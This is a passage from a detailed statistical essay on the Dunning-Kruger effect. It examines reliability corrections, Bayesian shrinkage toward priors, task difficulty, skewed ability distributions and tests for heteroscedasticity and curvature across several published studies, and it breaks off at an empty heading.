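Their figures match what we get by reading the corrected line at the quartiles' actual scores, but it should be read at the quartiles' expected skill, because the horizontal axis now represents skill. The average score in the class was 28.5. With a reliability of 0.50, the bottom quartile's expected skill was about 25.4 points, so its guess of 30.4 was about 5 points too high. The top quartile's expected skill was about 31.7, so its guess of 32.9 was also slightly too high. On the percentile scale, we would expect the bottom quartile to score at about the 31st percentile on another exam, which reduces its overestimate from 46 points (the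 difference between the quartile averages) to about 30. The correction removes a third or more of the overestimate, but a considerable gap remains.

This correction may be too large, because real changes in skill can also lower the correlation between two exams five weeks apart. Some students who did badly on the first exam may have studied harder for the second, and others may have found the later material more difficult. If the reliability was 0.7, the bottom quartile's expected skill would be about 24.1 and its overestimate about 6.3 points.

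In a second study, Ehrlinger and colleagues used a debating tournament at Cornell University. Pairs of students debated in six preliminary rounds and learned no results until all six were over. After each round, they filled in a form estimating the score the judge had given them. Judges used a 30-point scale but mostly gave scores from 22 to 27. The researchers analyzed the 58 debaters who had filled in the form for at least three rounds.

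The judges' scores were consistent from round to round, with a reliability of 0.85, so there was little luck to remove. On the fitted line, the correction reduced the weakest debaters' overestimate from 2.0 points to 1.9. The top debaters, whose estimates had been about right, overestimated themselves by 0.1 after the correction. The bottom quartile's average guess of 24.9 and average score of about 23.8 were only 1.1 points apart, so the size of the gap at the bottom is less certain than it appears from the fitted line.

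Ehrlinger and colleagues did not try to correct the number of debates each team won for luck. The organizers matched winners with winners and losers with losers, so a team that won one round met a stronger opponent in the next. This matching makes results vary from round to round even if nobody's luck changes, so a reliability calculated from them would be far too low. The same problem can arise in any competition that matches people by their earlier results.

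### Earlier grades as an instrument

Feld and colleagues avoided several of these difficulties by asking their Maastricht students to predict their grades before the exam, when they couldn't know how lucky they would be. To encourage honest answers, the researchers held a lottery for €20 vouchers, open to students whose prediction came within a quarter of a grade point of their actual grade. Of the 89 students on the course, 75 filled in the questionnaire, and 67 had the grades needed for the analysis.

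The instrument was each student's average first-year grade, usually based on eight courses. It was strong enough to use because students with an average one point higher scored 0.86 points higher on the exam, and the averages accounted for 36% of the variance in exam grades.

With the instrument, the gap fell by 0.60 points for each extra point of grade, compared with 0.77 without it. Adjusting for gender, nationality and field of study had little effect. The difference between the two slopes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the corrected slope is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to −0.46.

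These slopes imply that b was 0.40 and the reliability of the exam was about 0.58. Luck therefore produced 0.17 of the original slope of 0.77, or a little over a fifth. For a student at the 10th percentile of skill, with a predicted exam grade of 4.49, the correction reduces the overestimate from 2.1 grade points to 1.8. (Feld and colleagues print 1.41, but their coefficients don't give that number.) A student at the 90th percentile, with a predicted grade of 7.83, underestimates by 0.4 points before the correction and 0.2 after it.

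Students know their earlier grades, so someone who was lucky in the first year may have become more confident, and luck in the instrument would then be related to overconfidence. Feld and colleagues think this effect was small because good and bad luck mostly cancel over eight courses, and because students had received the last of those grades at least eight months before the exam. The delay is not very reassuring, since students can look up their grades at any time. But this effect would make the corrected slope too shallow, so it can't explain why a slope remained.

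The first-year average also differs from a second version of the exam because it measures how good students are at economics courses in general, whereas the exam tested one subject. If students judge their general standing better than their grasp of a particular course, using the average as an instrument will make their predictions look less regressive than they were.

The researchers left out data that didn't fit the method's assumptions. They excluded the predicted percentiles they had collected because luck in a percentile can't be independent of skill, since the best student can't move up and the worst can't move down. They also excluded a second course because many of its students got the highest possible grade.

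Dunning calls this a "smart technique" that he and his colleagues now use whenever they can.

### When people know how lucky they were

The reliability correction removes too much if people can tell which answers they got right. The student with a skill of 12 who scored 9 misjudged her score only because she didn't notice her slips. If she had noticed them and guessed 9, there would have been no gap for the correction to remove.

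We can keep b at 0.5, as in the worked example, and vary how far people's estimates follow their luck. In the following table, people either ignore luck, count it at half its value (as they do with skill), or count it in full. The true slope of the gap against skill is −0.5 in all three cases.

| Method | Estimates ignore luck | Estimates count half of luck | Estimates count all luck |
|---|---|---|---|
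| No correction | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Correction for reliability | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| Grouping by a second test | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Second test as an instrument | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When estimates include half of the luck in the score, the uncorrected slope is already right, and dividing it by the reliability makes the relationship between skill and overconfidence look too weak. If people were better judges, with a b of 0.8, and their estimates followed luck as much as skill, the correction would wrongly make skill and overconfidence look unrelated.

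A separate second test is not affected, because knowing about their luck on the first test doesn't help people predict their luck on the second. Feld and colleagues conclude the same about instruments for studies that collect estimates after the test. Splitting a single test doesn't give this protection, because the self-estimate covers both halves and so reflects known luck in the half the researcher uses for grouping. With half of luck counted, using one half as an instrument for the other gives −0.38, the same error as the reliability correction.

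How much people know about their luck is uncertain. Jansen and colleagues fitted a model in which everyone is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model fit best when people misjudged whether they were right on 40% of their grammar answers and 45% of their logic answers, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that estimates followed luck only weakly. But stronger prior beliefs about ability would also flatten the line in their model, so these percentages are not direct measurements.

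With two equivalent tests, a researcher can check more directly whether people's estimates ignore luck. If they do, the estimates should covary equally with scores on the test people estimated and on the other test. Any extra covariance with the estimated test comes from luck that people noticed, and dividing it by the variance of luck gives the share of luck they included in their estimates. In the worked example, where the variance of luck is 20, covariances of 50 and 40 would mean that people included half of it. The tests need to be close together in time, because a change in skill between them would also lower the covariance with the other test.

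The choice of correction also depends on what the researcher wants to know. As Replication Index argues, a score contains no error as a record of that particular test. Ehrlinger's weakest students overestimated their result on the exam they had just taken by about 8 points, however reliable the exam was. The same guesses about their next exam would have been about 5 points too high.

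## Changing the difficulty of the task

After a researcher removes luck from the performance score, low scorers usually still guess too high and high scorers too low. Sensible people with little evidence about how well they did would show the same pattern, because their best guess would lie partway between that evidence and what they expect of people in general. Researchers can distinguish this explanation from a lack of insight among the unskilled by making the task feel easier or harder and checking whose guesses are less accurate.

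### Guessing from weak evidence

Suppose a woman takes a 20-question quiz. Beforehand, she thinks of herself as a typical member of a group whose skill T has an average of m and a variance of V. Statisticians call this starting belief a prior. The quiz leaves her with an impression of how well she did, y, which equals her skill plus random error with a variance of N. If skill and error are both normally distributed, the most probable value of T is the one that minimizes

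(T − m)² / V + (y − T)² / N

The first term grows as T moves away from what she expected, and the second grows as T moves away from her impression. Setting the derivative to zero gives (T − m)/V = (y − T)/N, and solving for T gives

best guess = m + w(y − m), where w = V / (V + N)

Impressions are right on average at every level of skill, so people with skill T guess m + w(T − m) on average. This is the straight line from the second section, with slope b = w, which is below 1 whenever impressions contain any error. Correcting for luck in the score recovers b, so it can't bring the slope up to 1.

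For example, suppose the average skill is 12 out of 20, V is 9 and N is 18, so w is one-third. People with a skill of 6 guess 10 on average, and people with a skill of 18 guess 14. The first group overestimates its skill by 4 points and the second underestimates it by 4, although everyone has equally good evidence and uses it in the same way. If N were only 1, w would be 0.9 and the average guesses would be 6.6 and 17.4.

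This rule is the best one for a person who doesn't know where she stands. It reduces the average squared error to 6, from the 18 that would result if people reported their raw impressions. But people near the middle get most of the benefit. For someone with a skill of 6, the expected squared error is 18 either way, and anyone further from the average, in either direction, would do better to report the raw impression.

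### What should happen when a task feels hard

Weak evidence explains the lopsided 1999 plot only when combined with a general bias. In *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006), Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman proposed that this bias depends on how hard the task feels. People who find a task easy think they did well and don't allow enough for everyone else finding it easy too. People who find it hard make the opposite mistake. In this version of the noise-plus-bias account, a harder task lowers the whole line of guesses.

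If guesses about rank don't change with skill at all, the account predicts the following errors in percentile points:

| How the task feels | Average guess | Bottom quartile's error | Top quartile's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65 | +52.5 | −22.5 |
| In between | 50 | +37.5 | −37.5 |
| Hard | 35 | +22.5 | −52.5 |

When a task feels hard, the best performers become the worst judges of their own rank. If unskilled people misjudge their rank because they alone can't recognize their own mistakes, they should remain the worst judges on hard tasks too.

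Burson and her colleagues tested this in three studies. In the first, students answered either 20 easy or 20 hard questions about the University of Chicago. They then estimated their number of correct answers and their percentile, and rated the quiz's difficulty. The easy quiz produced the usual pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves by more than high scorers underestimate themselves. Both groups gave lower estimates on the hard quiz, so low scorers overestimated themselves less and high scorers underestimated themselves more. On that quiz, the two groups judged their percentile about equally well, and the low scorers judged their number of correct answers more accurately.

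The second study used ten sets of questions on five subjects, at two levels of difficulty. Students estimated their percentile and rated how hard the questions were for themselves and for others. In the third, students made as many words of four, five and six letters as they could from a ten-letter word, then estimated their points and their percentile. As predicted, in both studies top performers judged their rank better on the easier tasks and bottom performers did so on the harder ones. Ehrlinger and colleagues, who disagree with the conclusion, say that people's estimates in these studies were only weakly related to their performance and strongly related to whether they had the easy or the hard version.

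Krajč and Ortmann's *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?* (2007) raises two doubts about these results. Burson and her colleagues paid a flat fee, so the students had no financial reason to guess carefully. The reliability of the tests also varied with their difficulty. Krueger and Mueller's easier tests were more reliable than their harder ones, while Burson's easier tests were less reliable. However, reliability can't explain why the larger error moved from the bottom performers to the top performers, because that requires everyone's guess to fall.

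Low scorers' guesses were accurate on the hard tasks because everyone guessed low, not because low scorers had gained insight. So the reversal undermines Kruger and Dunning's argument that low scorers' larger errors show poorer insight. It doesn't show that skilled and unskilled people have equal insight, since a real difference could exist even when everyone's guesses shift together.

### The defenders' answer

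Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the original tasks were hard too. On average, students in the 1999 studies answered only 66% of the grammar questions and 49% of the card puzzles correctly, and the bottom quartile still greatly overestimated its rank.

But Burson's argument concerns how hard a task feels. The tests in the three 1999 studies whose questions had right answers, and Ehrlinger's psychology exam, did not feel very hard to the people who did worst on them. The bottom quartiles thought they had got more than half of the questions right, even on the card puzzles, where they had solved almost none.

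The defenders could reasonably answer that failing to notice the difficulty is just what they mean by a lack of insight. Both sides may therefore be right about different tasks. People can tell that a question about an obscure fact is hard because they know that they don't know the answer, but they can miss the difficulty of a logic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. Kruger and Dunning had already exempted tasks where people can't produce a plausible answer, but a theory that covers only tasks whose difficulty people miss is narrower than the claim that incompetent people don't know they are incompetent.

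Ehrlinger and her colleagues also objected that trivia and word games were unfamiliar tasks and that Burson had picked them from the extremes of difficulty. They preferred real exams and debates. In their debating tournament, the weakest quarter thought they had won 59% of their rounds but won only 22%, while the strongest quarter thought they had won 95% and won 77%. This is fair evidence that the weakest often misjudge themselves the most on tasks people choose for themselves. The noise-plus-bias account is consistent with that if such tasks usually leave people feeling they have done well.

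Their other reply was a calculation using four sets of data, three of them from 1999. They estimated how much people's guesses about their rank depended on their guesses about their own score and the average score, then replaced one of these score guesses at a time with the true value. If people in the bottom quartile had known their own scores, their average guess about their rank on the test would have dropped from the 58th percentile to the 28th, compared with a true position at the 13th. If they had known the average score instead, their average guess would have risen to the 63rd, because low scorers also overestimated other people's scores.

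The calculation shows that low scorers misjudge their rank mostly because they misjudge their own score, which usefully corrects Burson's emphasis on how people judge others. It doesn't show that low scorers lack an ability that high scorers have. If every student guessed that they had got 70% right, those who had really got 33% would make the largest errors about their own score, and the calculation would give the same result.

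### Overestimating your score and underestimating your rank

The theory in *The trouble with overconfidence* explains why hard tasks should push guesses about scores and rank in opposite directions. Moore and Healy treat a person's score as the sum of the average score on the quiz, S, which is higher for easier quizzes, and the person's own deviation from that average, L. Nobody knows either in advance. People expect S to be m, with a variance of v<sub>S</sub>, and L to be zero, with a variance of v<sub>L</sub>. After the quiz, each person has an impression y of their own score, with an error variance of v<sub>E</sub>.

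If we write V for the sum of the three variances, the best guesses are

own score = m + (v<sub>S</sub> + v<sub>L</sub>)/V × (y − m)

another person's score = m + v<sub>S</sub>/V × (y − m)

(Moore and Healy print (v<sub>L</sub> + v<sub>E</sub>)/V as the weight on the prior for one's own score. Their assumptions give v<sub>E</sub>/V, and the printed weight is correct for the other person's score.)

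The second guess stays closer to m because a bad impression has two possible causes. The quiz may have been hard, which would lower everyone's score, or the person may have done badly, which isn't evidence of how anyone else did.

Suppose people expect an average of 5 out of 10, and the three variances are 6, 3 and 1. On a hard quiz with an average score of 1, people guess on average that they got 1.4 and that someone else got 2.6. They overestimate their score yet believe they did worse than others. On an easy quiz with an average of 9, they guess 8.6 for themselves and 7.4 for someone else, so both errors reverse.

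To test the theory, Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 trivia quizzes of 10 questions each, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. The students assigned a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They did this before each quiz and again afterwards, before seeing the answers, and earned more if their probabilities were accurate. Before the quizzes, they expected an average score of 5.36 for both themselves and the other person, so they showed no better-than-average effect.

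| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Average guess of own score | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Overestimate of own score | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Overestimate of own advantage over the other person | +0.48 | +0.04 | −1.36 |

The last row adjusts for the actual difference between each student's score and the other person's. Across the 18 quizzes, the two kinds of overestimation correlated at −0.64. Within a single quiz the correlation was +0.29, because a high guess about one's own score raises both measures.

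Some of the overestimation on the hard quizzes must come from the floor of the scale, but the floor doesn't so easily explain the students' belief that others had done better. The theory predicts that belief even without a floor. It also fits the finding that students who spread their probabilities over a wider range of scores, and so were less sure of themselves, overestimated more on the hard quizzes (a correlation of 0.47) and underestimated more on the easy ones (0.45).

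These results give a reason for the shared bias in Burson's account. If a task turns out easier than people expected, most of them can sensibly conclude that they are probably above average, without any wish to flatter themselves. But this reasoning can't justify optimism that persists across many tasks, because people would learn to expect easier tasks.

### Skewed ability at selective universities

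Krajč and Ortmann offered a different explanation, in which skilled and unskilled people judge themselves equally well. Most of the evidence for the Dunning–Kruger effect came from students at Cornell, which admitted 29% of its applicants. If ability in the population follows a bell curve, a university that takes only the upper tail will have many students just above the cut-off and few far above it. Grade inflation has made grades less informative, so they don't help the students near the cut-off find their place. Between 1965 and 2000, the share of A's at Cornell rose from 17.5% to 40%.

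In their simplest example, 15 people have four levels of skill, with eight people at level 1, four at level 2, two at level 3 and one at level 4. Everyone is equally likely to misjudge their level by one or two steps, up or down, but nobody can go below level 1 or above level 4. The eight people at the bottom can therefore only err upward. The average perceived level is 2.12, compared with a true average of 1.73. (Krajč and Ortmann's text gives 3.26 and 2.88, which don't follow from their table.)

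The average error is +0.74 at level 1 and −0.74 at level 4, so the limits alone don't make the errors lopsided. The lopsidedness appears when we form quartiles, because ability is skewed. The bottom quartile consists entirely of people at level 1, while the top quartile also includes people from levels 3 and 2, which shrinks its average error to −0.30. Percentiles make the difference even larger. A person who moves up from level 1 to level 2 passes many people and gains about 40 percentile points, whereas one who moves down from level 4 to level 3 loses only 10.

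This argument depends on the shape of the distribution, which we can check roughly against the scores that Ehrlinger and colleagues report. If ability is skewed as Krajč and Ortmann suppose, the bottom quartile should be much closer to the average than the top quartile is. In grammar, the bottom quartile was 20 percentage points below the average and the top quartile was only 16 above it. In logic and on the psychology exam, the distances were about equal. None of these tests shows much sign of the skew, though a ceiling on the scores could hide some of it.

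Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues (2013), in *How unaware are the unskilled?*, tested the explanation in three studies. They checked whether data that show the Dunning–Kruger effect meet the explanation's statistical assumptions and, when they do, whether the explanation reproduces people's errors. It failed to predict how poor performers misjudged themselves but did much better for top performers. Three of the four researchers, including Dunning and Kruger, had helped to develop the dual-burden account, but their result also partly contradicted their earlier work, suggesting that the 1999 paper had underrated the accuracy of top performers. The test is evidence against equal errors that are cut off at the ends of the scale, but not against guesses that shrink toward a prior, which Krajč and Ortmann left out of their model.

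Their broader point, that people need informative feedback, has some support. In *How to undo biased self-assessments*, Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009) found in a field experiment that general information greatly improved students' predictions of their exam results, and that the predictions began to improve even before the students saw their midterm results. But feedback doesn't always eliminate overconfidence. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and got feedback afterward. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, yet their predictions were still too high.

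### Artifact, bias or sound inference?

Shrinking toward a prior is something people do when they estimate their own skill, not an artifact of measurement. It is a bias only if they give their evidence the wrong weight, which we can check by grouping them by their guesses. If their guesses are sound inferences, people who guess 10 should have an average skill of 10, and average scores should rise by one point for each extra point guessed.

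The Maastricht economics students come close to meeting the second requirement, even though their predictions were strongly regressive. Each extra point of predicted grade went with about 1.26 points of actual grade, and the difference from 1 could be due to chance. They don't meet the first requirement, because their predictions were roughly 0.8 of a grade point too high on average. In the worked example from earlier sections, people who guess 10 points higher score only 4 points higher, so they trust their impressions too much even though their estimates are regressive.

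Moore and Healy don't think people are perfectly rational, and their theory requires only that guesses fall between the prior and the evidence. The students in their study were too sure of themselves, since the ranges they considered about 90% likely to contain the true score did so only 73% of the time. People who overrate their evidence should shrink their guesses too little toward the prior, so this kind of overconfidence would make the line steeper, not flatter.

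The prior also has to be reasonable. A student with years of poor marks in mathematics can't reasonably assume to begin with that she is typical. Sound inference is also compatible with a real difference in insight. Suppose that in the quiz example the variance of the error in people's impressions is 18 for those with a skill of 6 but only 3 for those with a skill of 18, and that each group weighs its impressions accordingly. The less skilled group still guesses 10, while the more skilled group now guesses 16.5 instead of 14. The gaps become +4 and −1.5. Both groups have reasoned correctly from their evidence, but the less skilled group had worse evidence. Jansen and colleagues later used a Bayesian model to look for this kind of difference.

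## Testing whether low performers judge themselves less well

Noise and a general bias can produce almost any straight-line relationship between performance and self-estimates, so a straight line alone can't show that low performers judge themselves less well. If they do, their self-estimates may scatter more widely around the line, or the line may bend. Researchers have looked for both signs, with mixed results, and most of the differences they have found are small.

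### Scatter and curvature

In the last version of the quiz example, people's impressions had an error variance of 18 at a skill of 6 but only 3 at a skill of 18. If everyone simply reports their impression, the guesses are right on average at every level of skill, so the line is straight. But the guesses have a standard deviation of 4.2 points in the less skilled group and 1.7 in the more skilled group. Statisticians call this unequal scatter heteroscedasticity.

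If people instead weigh their impressions sensibly against their prior, the two groups guess 10 and 16.5 on average, and people with the average skill of 12 guess 12. Guesses rise by a third of a point for each point of skill in the lower half and by three-quarters of a point in the upper half, so the line bends upward. But the difference in scatter almost disappears, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.3, because the less skilled group has worse impressions but relies on them less.

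A real difference in insight can make self-estimates scatter unequally without curving the trend, or curve the trend with hardly any difference in scatter. In the extreme case, unskilled people with no idea how they did would all guess the average, so their guesses would not scatter at all.

### The Glejser test

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed one test for each sign. For scatter they used the Glejser test, which has three steps:

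1. Fit a straight line that predicts self-estimates from scores.
2. Measure how far each person's self-estimate lies above or below the line, ignoring the direction.
3. Correlate these distances with the scores.

A negative correlation means that low scorers' estimates lie further from the line than high scorers' do. Regressive estimates and general optimism alone don't produce a negative correlation, because the line's slope and height already account for them.

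These correlations can be small even when the difference in scatter is substantial. If estimates are normally distributed around the line and their spread changes steadily with score, the bottom quartile's estimates are about 10% more spread out than the top quartile's when the correlation is −0.05, about 20% when it is −0.10, and about 40% when it is −0.17.

The test measures how predictable people's estimates are, not how accurate they are. In the worked example from earlier sections, someone who scores 37.3 and guesses 52.9 overestimates by 15.6 points, but the test counts their distance as zero because they are exactly on the line. The test also ignores whether people guess too high or too low, as Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*. And if high scorers' guesses crowd against the top of the scale, those guesses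 will scatter less even without any special insight.

### Quadratic regression

To look for a curve, a researcher fits two equations to the same data, where E is the self-estimate and P the performance score:

E = a + bP

E = a + bP + cP²

If c is positive, the line gets steeper as scores rise. The researcher then checks how much the squared term adds to R², the share of the variance in self-estimates that the equation accounts for. If the simple form of the noise-plus-bias account is correct, c should be close to zero.

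This test cannot detect a difference in insight that changes only the scatter of the guesses. A ceiling on the guesses can also hide a curve by flattening the line at the top. Other things can produce a curve, such as an uneven answer scale or a performance test that measures poorly at low scores.

According to *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues, 2022), Gignac and Zajenkowski recommended accepting the effect only if both tests are significant. This rule is too strict, because the sixfold difference in error variance in the quiz example would usually show up in only one of them.

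### The dispute over IQ points

Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 people from the general community a test of abstract reasoning, the Advanced Raven's Progressive Matrices. Participants also rated their own intelligence, compared with other people's, by marking one of 25 boxes in a row running from very low to very high. The researchers converted the boxes to IQ points in steps of 5, so that the lowest became 40, the middle 100 and the highest 160. Participants rated themselves at 124 on average, while their measured average was 102.

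The Glejser correlation was −0.05, not statistically significant, and the relationship between self-estimates and measured intelligence was almost perfectly linear. With 929 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.11 to +0.01. The bottom quartile's estimates could therefore have been up to about 25% more spread out than the top quartile's, so the result rules out a large difference in scatter but not a smaller one.

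In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, the philosopher Avram Hiller (2023) objected to the conversion into IQ points. He argued that someone who marks box 20 of 25 probably means that they are smarter than about 80% of people, which is an IQ of about 112. Gignac and Zajenkowski recorded this answer as 135, which only 1% of people exceed. Hiller thought this exaggerated the errors of intelligent people and hid the larger errors of less intelligent people.

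The LessWrong post *The Dunning-Kruger of disproving Dunning-Kruger* makes the same criticism. It reads the boxes as percentiles and recovers the familiar plot, in which the bottom quartile scores near the 14th percentile but places itself just above the 60th. This shows that the conversion distorted the gaps, but noise and bias would produce the same plot.

The conversion couldn't have affected the two tests in the way Hiller describes. Both tests use distances from a fitted line, and that line moves with the self-estimates when every estimate is multiplied by 5 and increased by a constant. Gignac and Zajenkowski had noted in their paper that the original 25-point scale gave the same results.

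Hiller's own conversion uses unequal steps. Moving from box 13 to box 14 adds 1.5 IQ points, while moving from box 24 to box 25 adds 7.5. Since most people marked boxes in the upper half, this stretches the high self-estimates and should make an upward curve easier to find. In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski repeated their analysis with these values and still found no evidence for the effect.

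Hiller is still right about the more general point that we can't be sure whether a line is straight unless we know that the steps of the answer scale are equal, because stretching one end of the scale can bend or straighten the line. He recommends asking people to estimate their percentile or test score, or to place themselves on a bell curve of IQ scores.

### When a study is too small to find a difference

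Hofer and colleagues used the bell-curve method with 281 people, mostly university students, who estimated their IQ and then took verbal, numerical and spatial tests. The Glejser correlation was −0.17 for verbal intelligence and between −0.06 and +0.04 for numerical, spatial and general intelligence. For general intelligence the confidence interval ran from −0.22 to +0.06, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference as large as the one for verbal intelligence. A curve in the numerical results disappeared when they removed one participant.

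Lebuda and colleagues asked two groups, of 425 and 317 people, to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a brick. Judges rated the ideas. Participants rated their own creativity before and after the task, both in general and compared with others, which gave four comparisons in each group. All eight Glejser correlations were negative, averaging about −0.10, and four were significant. Only one of the eight tests for a curve was significant, and that result did not recur in the other group.

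The researchers conclude that there is no strong support for the effect, and add that reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take more than 780 people. All eight results are negative, which looks more like a small difference than no difference, although they come from only two groups of people and are not independent. Clearer Thinking, the website that published Greenberg and Cobeta's intelligence study, reports positive results from both tests but has doubts about what they mean.

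### Two national samples

Larger samples have produced clearer curves. Curtis Dunkel, Joseph Nedelec and Dimitri van der Linden (2023) used Add Health, a nationally representative US survey. Participants rated their intelligence compared with others their age on a six-point scale, and their intelligence in general on a four-point scale. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) reports that Dunkel and his colleagues found a modest effect, with a 1.1% improvement in fit.

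Adamecz and colleagues studied 4,429 of about 17,000 people in a group born in Britain in one week of 1970. They combined 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16 into a measure of ability, and seven questions answered at 10 and 16 into a measure of self-assessment. The questions included "Are you good at mathematics?" and whether the statement "I am clever" applied. The self-assessment measure had a reliability of 0.68. The ability measure had a reliability of about 0.90, so luck in the tests is a much smaller problem than usual.

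In units of standard deviations, where A is ability, the best-fitting curve was

self-assessment = −0.119 + 0.553A + 0.119A²

R² rose from 25.0% with a straight line to 27.6% with the curve. The slope changes considerably along the curve, even though the gain in R² looks small. Self-assessments rise by 0.32 for each unit of ability at one standard deviation below average ability, and by 0.79 at one standard deviation above it. People two standard deviations below average rate themselves a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the straight line predicts.

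Adamecz and colleagues describe the gain as 10%, because 2.6 is about a tenth of 25.0. They compare it with the 1.1% from the US survey and with the threshold of 2–4% that Gignac and Zajenkowski had proposed for an effect worth caring about. If those figures are shares of all the variance, as such figures usually are, they should be compared with 2.6%. The British curve is still larger than the US one, but it falls near the bottom of the threshold range rather than far above it.

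When the researchers removed the top and bottom 10% of the ability range, the coefficient on the squared term rose slightly to 0.147, so the curve doesn't depend on a few extreme people. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability, but the curve had much the same shape for both.

The choice of scale affects the curve more. When the researchers converted both measures into percentiles, the curve added only 0.5 percentage points to R². This is the problem Hiller raised. Nobody knows how large a difference in self-belief separates "applies somewhat" from "applies very much". If the seven questions distinguish well between confident pupils but poorly between unconfident ones, they could produce part of the curve.

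The study also measured how clever pupils believe they are, which they may judge from years of marks and comments from teachers. The curve might therefore mean that feedback is clearer for strong pupils. It doesn't show that weak pupils fail to notice their mistakes, which was Kruger and Dunning's question.

### A model of how people judge their own answers

Jansen and colleagues tested that idea more directly. They obtained the closest available versions of Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic tests, each with 20 questions and five possible answers per question. For each test, they recruited about 4,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded, among others, people who twice failed questions about the instructions, finished in under five minutes or shared an internet address, which left 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for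 logic. After the test, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly.

The researchers modeled each participant as a sensible statistician who works out their own ability from the test. A person with ability θ has the following chance of answering a question of difficulty β correctly:

q = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The 0.2 is the chance of guessing correctly among five options. As ability rises relative to difficulty, q moves from 0.2 toward 1.

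But people don't know for certain which of their answers are right. The model gives them an error rate, ε, which is the chance that they are mistaken about whether a particular answer is right. They then believe that an answer is right with probability

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

With an error rate of 0.4, someone who got 4 of the 20 questions right would recognize 2.4 of those answers as right and mistake 6.4 of the 16 wrong answers for right ones, and so would estimate a score of 8.8. Someone who got 16 right would estimate 11.2. An actual difference of 12 points becomes a difference of 2.4 in the estimates. At an error rate of 0.5, people's beliefs about their answers would contain no information about which ones were right.

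People in the model also have a prior about their ability, which is a bell curve with an adjustable average and a standard deviation of 1. They have a similar prior about how hard the questions are. They use Bayes' rule to combine these beliefs with their impressions of each answer, then turn the result into an estimated score. Raising the average of the ability prior lifts the line of estimates, and raising the error rate flattens it.

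The researchers fitted two versions. In one, everybody has the same error rate. The other lets the error rate fall steadily as scores rise:

ε = ε₀ − α × (score / 20)

This is Kruger and Dunning's explanation in mathematical form. Both versions use the same prior for everybody.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.17 | 9.45 |
| Average estimated score | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Error rate if it is the same for everyone | 40% | 45% |
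| Error rate at a score of 0, if it varies | 45% | 50% |
| Error rate at a score of 20, if it varies | 35% | 35% |
| Sum of squared errors, same error rate | 49,592 | 55,801 |
| Sum of squared errors, varying error rate | 49,073 | 54,912 |
| Likelihood-ratio χ² | 36.95 | 56.91 |

The likelihood-ratio test is used to check whether adding the parameter α improves the fit by more than chance would. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence for a varying error rate is very strong in both studies. Dunning relied on these results in his exchange with McIntosh and Della Sala.

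Letting the error rate vary improves the fit only slightly. In grammar, it reduces the sum of squared errors by 1%, and the model's typical error in predicting a person's estimate falls from 3.76 points to 3.74. In logic, the reduction is 1.6%. We can calculate χ² from the table by multiplying the number of people by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sums of squared errors. With 300 people instead of 3,515, the same 1% improvement would have given a χ² of about 3.2, which would not have been significant.

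The estimated differences in insight are small too. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the bottom quartile in grammar averages about 6 and the top quartile about 14.5, which gives error rates of 42% and 38% in judging their own answers. In logic the rates are 46% and 40%. Even someone with a perfect score would misjudge 35% of their own answers. If the model is right, low performers judge their answers slightly less well than high performers do, but nearly everyone judges them poorly.

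### Why quartile plots couldn't separate the models

The two models look almost the same on a quartile plot because it has only four points, and both models can match its height and slope. Averaging within quartiles also hides the curve. The models differ mainly in their predictions for the lowest scorers, but the bottom quartile in grammar averages people who got nothing right with people who got about 7 right.

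We can estimate how much is lost by treating the difference as a simple quadratic curve. For grammar, the researchers' test for a curve implies that the squared term adds about 0.9 percentage points to R². A curve that strong raises the average estimates of the top and bottom quartiles by about 0.2 points out of 20 and lowers those of the middle quartiles by the same amount. It raises estimates by 0.8 points at a score of about 3, which is two standard deviations below the average.

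Few people score that low. Before collecting data, the researchers ran simulations based on pilot studies to see how many participants they would need. Even with samples of 4,000, only 85% of the grammar simulations and 82% of the logic simulations favored the version with a varying error rate. A study like Kruger and Dunning's, with 84 people taking the grammar test, had almost no chance of distinguishing between the models.

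### How many people does the curve affect?

In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2024), Gignac tried to measure the effect without relying on statistical significance. He fitted a straight line and then a LOESS curve, which joins many small local fits and can bend anywhere. He took the distance between them as the size of the effect.

Gignac applied this to two samples of about 3,500 people each, who had taken grammar and logic tests. The samples closely match those of Jansen and colleagues. The effect was at most 7 to 9 percentile points and appeared in only about 0.2% of participants, or roughly seven people per sample. These people scored about three standard deviations below the average, equivalent to an IQ of 55, and none did better than chance. If these are the same data as Jansen and colleagues used, three standard deviations below the average in grammar is a score of about 0.

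Gignac concludes that the effect is unlikely ever to be meaningful for an appreciable part of the population. His figures show that the curve departs noticeably from a straight line only at the very bottom, but they don't establish that only 0.2% of people have poorer insight. In the model by Jansen and colleagues, the error rate changes gradually over the whole range. A straight line can fit much of the resulting pattern, and Gignac's method counts only deviations from that line.

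### Could luck produce the curve?

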